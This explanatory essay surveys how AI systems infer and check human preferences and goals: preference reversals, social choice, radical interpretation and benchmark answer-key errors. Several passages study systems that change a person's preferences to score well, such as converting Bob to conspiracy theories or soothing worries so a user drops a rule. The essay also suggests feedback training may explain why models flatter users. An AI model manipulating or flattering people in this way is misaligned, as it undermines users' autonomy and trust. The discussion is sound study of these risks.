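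The experiments are good evidence that some preferences depend on how the question is asked, but not that people have no stable preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately matched the bets in expected value, which made them hard to compare. Presumably every student would have preferred either bet to losing $2, however the question was asked.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose a model of how people construct preferences. A person first evaluates each option by several separate values, such as comfort and cost, then weighs those values against one another according to the context, and then decides. The weighing sometimes fails. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may be unable to rank the options,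 even though they don't think the two are equally good.

A small improvement can help distinguish these cases. If two options are equally good, adding $100 to one should settle the choice, but it probably wouldn't settle this one. A reward function can't represent the difference because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or unequal.

### Goals that form during the work

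Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued in 1973 that some problems, which they called "wicked", have no definitive statement. To reduce poverty, for example, planners need to know what causes it, but each explanation points to a solution. If the cause is a lack of skills, the problem is education, and if it is a lack of jobs, the problem is the local economy. Planners can't gather all the relevant information first, because what is relevant depends on the solutions they have in mind, so they come to understand the problem by trying to solve it.

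The kitchen is a small example of this. A drawing with an island may reveal that the owner cares about talking to guests while cooking, which they hadn't thought to mention. But Rittel and Webber also warned that attempts at wicked problems have lasting consequences, so a city can't build a motorway just to find out whether it wants one. Drawings, paragraphs and prototypes are much easier to make and discard, so an AI system can use them to help someone discover a goal, provided it doesn't mistake the first acceptable draft for the goal itself.

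Ram and colleagues describe several ways systems do this. CASEbot asks open-ended questions that turn a vague health concern into an experiment the user can run on themselves. ImaginationVellum lets a designer arrange sketches on a canvas and generates new images from the arrangement, so each choice affects the next round. In such systems, different suggestions would have led the person to want something different.

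Almost none of the systems studied distinguish a tentative preference from a commitment. If someone planning a kitchen keeps a drawing because the island might be nice, a system that treats this as a decision will put an island in every later drawing. The person then never sees the alternatives that might have changed their mind.

### When the system changes the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what a system should aim for when its own actions can change what a person wants. In their model, the person has a state θ (theta), which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. The score for a course of action is

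score = Σ R(step t, judged by θ)

The sum runs over the steps, and somebody has to decide which θ does the judging.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown a theory at −100, but seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0 and there are three steps.

If we score each step by Bob's preferences at the time, showing him conspiracies at every step totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him. If we score every step by his final preferences, the total is 300, and the system would convert him even if there were only one step. If we score every step by his initial preferences, the total is −300, so the system does not convert him.

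Initial preferences can lock people in, although they may seem the safest standard. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would work to keep him one, even if he later changed his mind. Serving initial preferences can also lead a system to change a person into someone who regrets the change. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he rated every step at −10.

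Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards in all. The table shows the other five.

| Standard | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The preferences the person would have had without the system | It can't help them develop better ones, and it can still push Derek into poetry |
| Present preferences, as long as the system doesn't alter how they develop | It often leaves the system with nothing it may do |
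| Present preferences, looking only one step ahead | It allows clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later, and it limits what the system can do |
| One set of preferences that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person's preferences for the worse |
| At least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have | In many cases, only doing nothing qualifies |

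More evidence about the person wouldn't solve this, because Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. They also point out that people can judge the influence differently when the same mathematics describes a different story. If the numbers described someone who hated running at first and came to love it, many people would approve. The numbers alone therefore can't determine which influence is acceptable.

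These deliberately simple examples prove that each standard can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to using present preferences, and that standard training on human feedback comes closest to using final ones, since people judge an answer after reading it. This could help explain why language models flatter their users, though the match is only approximate. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system judged only on satisfying people's expressed preferences could do well either by respecting those preferences or by changing them.

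The assistant with the burger order is in a similar position. The user made the earlier rule to bind their later self, who now wants to be free of it. If the assistant had been trained to maximise satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe the user's worries about health until they no longer wanted the rule. The user would then be truly satisfied, but as a result of a change that might have horrified their earlier self.

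### When several people disagree

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, to handle disagreements between the people giving feedback. Training on feedback from many people already combines their preferences, usually without anyone choosing how. An explicit method could give more people a say, catch considerations that a narrow group would miss and make the result easier to accept.

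Reasonable methods of combining people's rankings can give different results. Suppose 23 colleagues who share a writing assistant rank three house styles, with the votes taken from an example by Conitzer et al.

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The same rankings produce a different winner under each of three voting methods. A Borda count gives each style two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the styles two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which forms a cycle. The method drops the narrowest of these results, A's win over B, and B comes first.

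Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a finding that fitting a single reward to comparisons from many people amounts to a Borda count. If all 23 colleagues compared every pair, the fitted reward would favour C, even though 13 of them prefer B to C. Nobody would have chosen that rule, and nobody could tell from the finished assistant that another rule favoured A.

A better method can't remove the problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The rule must rank one option above another if everyone prefers it, it must rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and it must not let one person decide every ranking. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that the second condition has to be relaxed, which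 still leaves many possible rules. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys circumstances in which current training methods provably violate conditions of this kind.

A vote may also be the wrong way to settle a question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that if most raters don't notice antisemitic tropes, a system trained on the majority's judgements will cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the people most affected, or letting copyright holders veto a use of their work that most users would enjoy. However, someone has to decide who counts as affected and who gets a veto, and people will disagree about that too. Sometimes the system can avoid a group decision. The colleagues who share the newsletter may need a single house style for it, but each of them can have their own for emails.

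### Is there always a fact about what someone wants?

When a person's preferences are undecided, changing or conflicting, it is unclear what a system is trying to find. The theorem that behaviour doesn't determine a reward still allows that the person has one, even if it can't be identified from behaviour alone. In *Radical interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) imagines an observer with far more evidence, who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would have done in other circumstances. The observer has to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean.

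Lewis uses principles to constrain the interpretation. Under the principle of charity, the observer assumes that Karl believes and wants roughly what we would in his place, given his life so far. Under the rationalization principle, Karl's beliefs and desires must make sense of his actions. Suppose Karl puts salt in his coffee. A desire for salty coffee would explain this, but the more charitable explanation is that he wanted sugar and picked up the wrong jar. If he does it every morning and smiles, the evidence suggests that he wants the salt.

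These principles serve much the same purpose as the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say people must share. They rule out the idea that Karl consistently wants the opposite of what he pursues. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* objects that the principles can become trivial. If the observer adjusts Karl's supposed desires to fit whatever he does, every action confirms the principles and they explain nothing. Charity limits such adjustments only to the extent that "what we would want" has a definite meaning.

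Other philosophers conclude that some questions of interpretation have no answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces this view to W. V. Quine, who argued that there is no unique correct account of what a person means and believes. A similar doubt applies to the student who chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. An observer with all of Lewis's facts would know exactly how the student responds to each question and why, but it isn't clear what further fact could settle which bet he really prefers.

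A defender of Lewis could reply that there must be another principle, perhaps that choices count for more than prices. But adopting that principle would seem more like deciding what the student prefers than discovering it. More plausibly, such gaps are real but local. The student has no settled preference between two nearly equal bets, but he certainly wants to win money, and a system that helped him lose it would be wrong.

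### Three ways to respond

One response to an unsettled preference is to idealise it, by aiming for what the person would want if they knew more and had thought harder. This works well when the problem is a missing fact. Someone with a nut allergy who unknowingly orders a dish containing nuts would not want it if they knew. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard idealisation as a partial solution and suggest combining models of people's limited reasoning with formal theories of how to reason about values.

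The best objection to inferring what an ideal version of a person would want is that there may be no single ideal version. Someone could know every fact about life as a poet and still want it, then later hate it while knowing the same facts. Reflection might also lead to different conclusions depending on which arguments the person hears first. If so, whoever chooses the order of the arguments also chooses the preference, and attributes it to a person who has never held it.

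Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences as the target with norms suited to the system's role. On their account, a good assistant doesn't claim to know more about a person than it does. It accepts that some choices are hard, respects the person's values and lets those values develop without manipulation, and considers other people too. The assistant still has to learn what the user wants, but the user's preferences alone no longer determine what counts as good help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that training on human feedback already works somewhat like this, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

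This gives the assistant a reason not to convert Bob even if he would end up satisfied. But people still disagree about what a good assistant should do with the burger order, and a norm against manipulation is useful only if they agree to some extent on what counts as manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the norms, which brings back the problems of social choice. Still, people may agree more easily on norms for a limited role than on everything they value. The 23 colleagues might never agree on a style, but they could probably agree that the assistant shouldn't secretly favour one.

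The remaining response is to help the person decide. For a hard choice, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the assistant should make sure the person is well informed and take no position on which option is best. For the kitchen, it could draw versions with and without an island and explain how much money and space each would take. This suits undecided people best, particularly when they can try the options and easily change their minds.

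The strongest objection is that no help is entirely neutral. The reversals between bets suggest that even asking people to price the bets instead of choosing between them can change their answer. Ram and colleagues describe a further risk, which they call induced intent. After many rounds of suggestions, people may believe that the system's idea was their own. They recommend recording which parts of a goal came from the user and which from the system, as the design exploration tool CoExploreDS already does.

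An assistant can also ask about a close decision in more than one way and show the person any conflict between the answers. This may not settle the person's preference, since the students playing for real money reversed their preferences even after careful instructions and reminders. If someone understands the conflict and stands by both answers, the assistant can still ask which bet they want to play, but it shouldn't assume the reply reveals what they wanted all along.

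## How can an inferred goal be checked when there is no answer key?

In one test of a shopping assistant, the task called for a black lamp, but the shop had several and the instructions didn't say which. The test accepted only one, so the assistant could choose sensibly and still fail. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the instructions, although the assistant also made a mistake later. It changed the order before the customer had listed every change, which locked the order, so the customer couldn't swap a backpack.

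The task comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer, following instructions that the assistant can't see. A run counts as a success only if the shop's final database is identical to the recorded one and the assistant has given the customer any required information. Yao, Shinn and colleagues knew that vague instructions would cause trouble, so they ran each shopping task more than 40 times and examined those with low success rates, but they apparently missed the problem with the lamp. Asking the customer wouldn't reliably help, because the customer's instructions don't specify a lamp either.

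Barke and colleagues ran 115 of the shopping tasks with GPT-4o, and 39 failed, for a success rate of 66%. They attribute a third of the failures, or 13 runs, to underspecified requests. If all 13 had succeeded, the rate would have been 77%. The real correction is probably smaller, because the lamp run contained a second mistake and the category also includes runs in which the assistant should have asked for a missing detail.

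Ambiguity distorts measures of consistency even more. The benchmark also reports how often a system succeeds at the same task several times in a row. An assistant that picked at random between two suitable lamps, only because it lacked the information to choose, would look erratic. It would pass half the time, but eight times in a row only 0.4% of the time.

### When the answer key is wrong

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures by agents that operate websites and desktop software in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. In 10.7% of them the agent had done the task, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. The share of wrong verdicts ranged from none of 24 on one benchmark to 5 of 23 on two others. These are shares of recorded failures, not of all runs, and the audit didn't cover undeserved passes.

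Agents can also pass tasks they should fail. The correct response to 24 airline tasks in a successor to τ-bench leaves the database unchanged. *Veritas* (2026) found that 23 of these tasks also don't require the agent to tell the customer anything in particular, so an agent that did nothing would get full marks on them.

A recorded answer can be wrong even when the task is unambiguous. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes a prompt that included a request to move a meeting two hours later and a rule that no meeting could end after 6 pm. The recorded answer had the meeting ending at 6:30, so a model that correctly refused to move it failed the test.

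Benchmark designers disagree about what to do with ambiguous tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* drops them, along with tasks with wrong answers, leaving 26 of the original 50. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) corrected errors in a set of data-processing tasks but deliberately left ambiguous requirements in. The corrections raised one agent's score from 22.66% to 32.51%. For one of the ambiguous requirements, the agent made a defensible choice of 2009/2010 as the relevant period, but the recorded answer used 2010/2011.

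Dropping ambiguous tasks makes the score fairer but removes the cases where an agent must work out what someone meant. Keeping them and scoring against a single recorded answer rewards luck, unless the task includes a clue or a user who knows the answer.

### Hiding a goal

Researchers can also create an answer key by hiding a known goal from a system and checking whether the system recovers it, as Ramírez and Geffner did with their planner. When the test uses simulated people, a good result is weak evidence about real people who behave differently.

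A perfect score may also be impossible. If a third of the hidden goals each have one equally plausible alternative, the best achievable average is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 83%. A system that scored 80% would therefore be close to the best possible, and one that scored 95% over many tasks would probably have had access to the answers.

When the hidden goal is a reward function, researchers can compare it with the inferred one directly or compare the behaviour that the two produce. These two comparisons can give conflicting results, as in the earlier example of the trip to work. Suppose the first column of the table is the true reward and a system might infer either of the other two.

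| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus to the café | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Café to work | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Walk to the park | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Park to work | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Correlation with the true reward | 1 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Best trip, with a discount of 0.9 | On foot | On foot | By bus |

The shaped reward leads to the right trip and the faulty one doesn't, even though the faulty reward's numbers are closer to those of the true reward. EPIC, a measure Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, deals with this problem by removing differences due to shaping and scale before comparing two rewards.

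Comparing behaviour also avoids the problem, but it can find differences only in the environments where someone runs the comparison. In the bus example, it would miss the difference between the true and shaped rewards that appeared when the bus took a new route. Both comparisons also require a known true reward, which researchers have for simulated people but not for real ones.

### Accepting more than one answer

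The simplest fix for the lamp task is to accept any black lamp. This works when many outcomes would satisfy the goal and somebody can describe the acceptable set. A set that is too narrow repeats the original mistake, while one that is too wide includes results the customer would reject, such as a black lamp at ten times the usual price.

A different approach is to ask several people how they read the request and score the system against all their answers. Suppose five annotators consider the request for a black lamp. Three think it means the desk lamp and two think it means the floor lamp. Majority scoring treats the desk lamp as correct and ignores the other two answers. To score against the whole split, let p be the probability that the system gives to the desk lamp, and average the squared error over the five annotators:

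penalty = 0.6 × (1 − p)² + 0.4 × p²

| Probability given to the desk lamp | Majority scoring | Penalty against all five (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Right | 0.240 |
| 0.99 | Right | 0.392 |
| 0.45 | Wrong | 0.263 |

Majority scoring can't distinguish the first system from the second. Scoring against the full split of opinion ranks the second system last, because it is almost certain about something people disagree on.

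This affects whether a system asks before acting. In the earlier example of when to ask, a right guess scored 10, a wrong one scored −30, and asking a question subtracted 1. Under these values, the system at 0.99 would order the desk lamp without asking, which two of the five annotators would consider wrong. The other two systems would ask first.

Five annotators are too few to measure precisely how opinion is split. If 80% of all people would choose the desk lamp, a sample of five would divide three to two in its favour about one time in five. Asking the same annotators again later could help reveal whether some of the disagreement is carelessness. Annotators are also guessing what somebody else wants. A system can match how people read the request and still be wrong about this customer, who may have wanted the floor lamp.

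Evaluations often don't record such disagreement. For *Benchmark Factory* (2026), three engineers reviewed 58 verdicts by an automatic grader and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had failed an agent for omitting details that weren't in the task. But only one engineer reviewed each task, so nobody knows whether the others would have found the same 13 verdicts arguable.

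### Finding faults without a model answer

In 1992, the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed a way for a tutoring system to check a student's work without comparing it with a model solution. His method, constraint-based tutoring, uses rules that every correct solution must satisfy. Each rule has one condition that determines when it applies and another that must then hold.

For example, a tutor could require all three bottom numbers in a fraction addition to be the same whenever the top number of the answer is the sum of the other two top numbers. A child who writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 breaks this rule, while one who writes 1/5 + 2/5 = 3/5 satisfies it. The rule doesn't apply to 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, because 5 isn't 1 + 1, so the tutor doesn't flag it.

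PROUST needed a description of the assignment to work out what a student was trying to do. With Ohlsson's approach, a tutor can detect the fault in 2/5 without knowing how the child got that answer or what they were aiming for. But the approach doesn't explain the fault, so the tutor can't tell whether the child has a false belief about fractions or just wasn't concentrating, and those call for different help.

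An answer can break no rules and still be wrong. For example, a database query can be well formed but answer a different question from the one in the exercise. SQL-Tutor, a constraint-based tutor for database queries, therefore stores a correct solution to each problem, and some of its rules compare the student's query with that solution.

Barke and colleagues apply much the same idea to agents. Each of their rules also has one condition for when it applies and another for what must then be true. For instance, when an assistant told a customer that 11 kinds of T-shirt were available, one rule triggered a recount from the shop's data, which showed that the number was wrong.

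They then tested whether a list of broken rules helped a language model diagnose failed shopping runs. When the assistant had misunderstood the customer's goal, the list raised the model's accuracy from 5.6% to 61.1%, though this category contained only six runs. When the request was underspecified, accuracy was zero with or without the list. This makes sense, since an assistant asked for a black lamp can pick the wrong one without breaking any rule.

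The rules can also come from what a piece of software claims to do. *SkillSpec* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) checked 515 "skills", reusable instructions and code for agents, and confirmed 763 defects in 239 of them. One skill's description said it joined audio files, but its code also deleted the originals. About 39% of the defects the method reported weren't real. The method also assumes that a skill's description matches what the user wants, so a skill that followed a wrong description would pass.

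### Testing a specification

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that a programmer can test code against a specification, but only the user can say whether the specification is right, because only the user knows what they meant. Since users have limited time, he proposes substitutes that do part of the checking for them.

One substitute for an answer key is to test the specification against examples of inputs and correct outputs, which doesn't require finished code. A specification is sound if it accepts the correct outputs and complete if it rejects wrong ones. A program estimates completeness by altering the correct outputs and counting how many altered versions the specification rejects.

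In Lahiri's example, a user asks to remove duplicates from a list and wants to drop every number that occurs more than once, so 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 3, 4. His specification requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the original list, and every number that occurs once in the original to be in the result. This accepts 1, 3, 4 and rejects both 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3. However, it also accepts 1, 3, 3, 4, which contains a duplicate, because 3 occurs only once in the original. The specification rejects two of these three altered outputs, so its completeness is two thirds.

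Even expert reviewers can miss such gaps. Lahiri describes a specification they had labelled "strong", for finding the items that two lists share. It required only that every item in the result be in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty result always satisfies it, even when the lists share items. Automated checks exposed this gap. Across the whole evaluation, they found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the reviewers had missed.

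These measures depend on good examples. A single example in which the list 1, 2, 3 stays unchanged fits both meanings of "remove duplicates". The altered outputs also have to resemble mistakes that people or language models actually make. An imperfect specification may still be useful. In one test on real bugs in large Java projects, specifications written by language models caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool had missed.

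Lahiri's other substitute is light interaction with users. TiCoder, a system his group developed, asks them to approve or reject results that differ among its candidate programs, then discards the programs their answers rule out.

In a study of 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-generated code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. They also reported less mental effort with TiCoder. The study was small and came from the group that built the system. Its tasks came from benchmarks, so the developers were presumably checking code against a goal they had been given. Checking code against a goal of their own could be easier or harder, particularly if they hadn't settled on one.

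### What an approval is worth

The 40% figure shows that professional developers usually misjudged the code when it was all they had, and people who can't program would probably do worse. The expert reviewers also approved an incomplete specification without noticing the gap, despite their training. A user's approval is therefore good evidence only if the user could have noticed that something was wrong.

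Suppose a fifth of a system's results are wrong, and users approve every correct result and 60% of the wrong ones. Then 13% of the approved results are wrong. If users approved only 10% of the wrong ones, 2.4% of the approved results would be wrong. A developer can estimate the share of wrong results that users approve by planting known mistakes among the real results, though the planted mistakes need to be about as hard to spot as real ones.

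Users may check each action more carefully if they are asked to approve fewer. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) asks the user to confirm only actions that change something, such as cancelling a booking, and first describes each one in ordinary language. These actions made up about one step in six. In airline tasks, each extra or missing action of this kind cut Claude Sonnet 4's odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for actions that only looked something up. Part of that difference arises because the test judges success mainly by the final state of the database.

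Agents did better with this system, but it also reminded them of the rules and trimmed their record of the conversation, so the confirmations may not explain all of the improvement. In addition, a language model played the user, with the customer's instructions available to it at every confirmation. A real customer might be tired of confirmations by the tenth one of the day and approve the wrong black lamp without looking.
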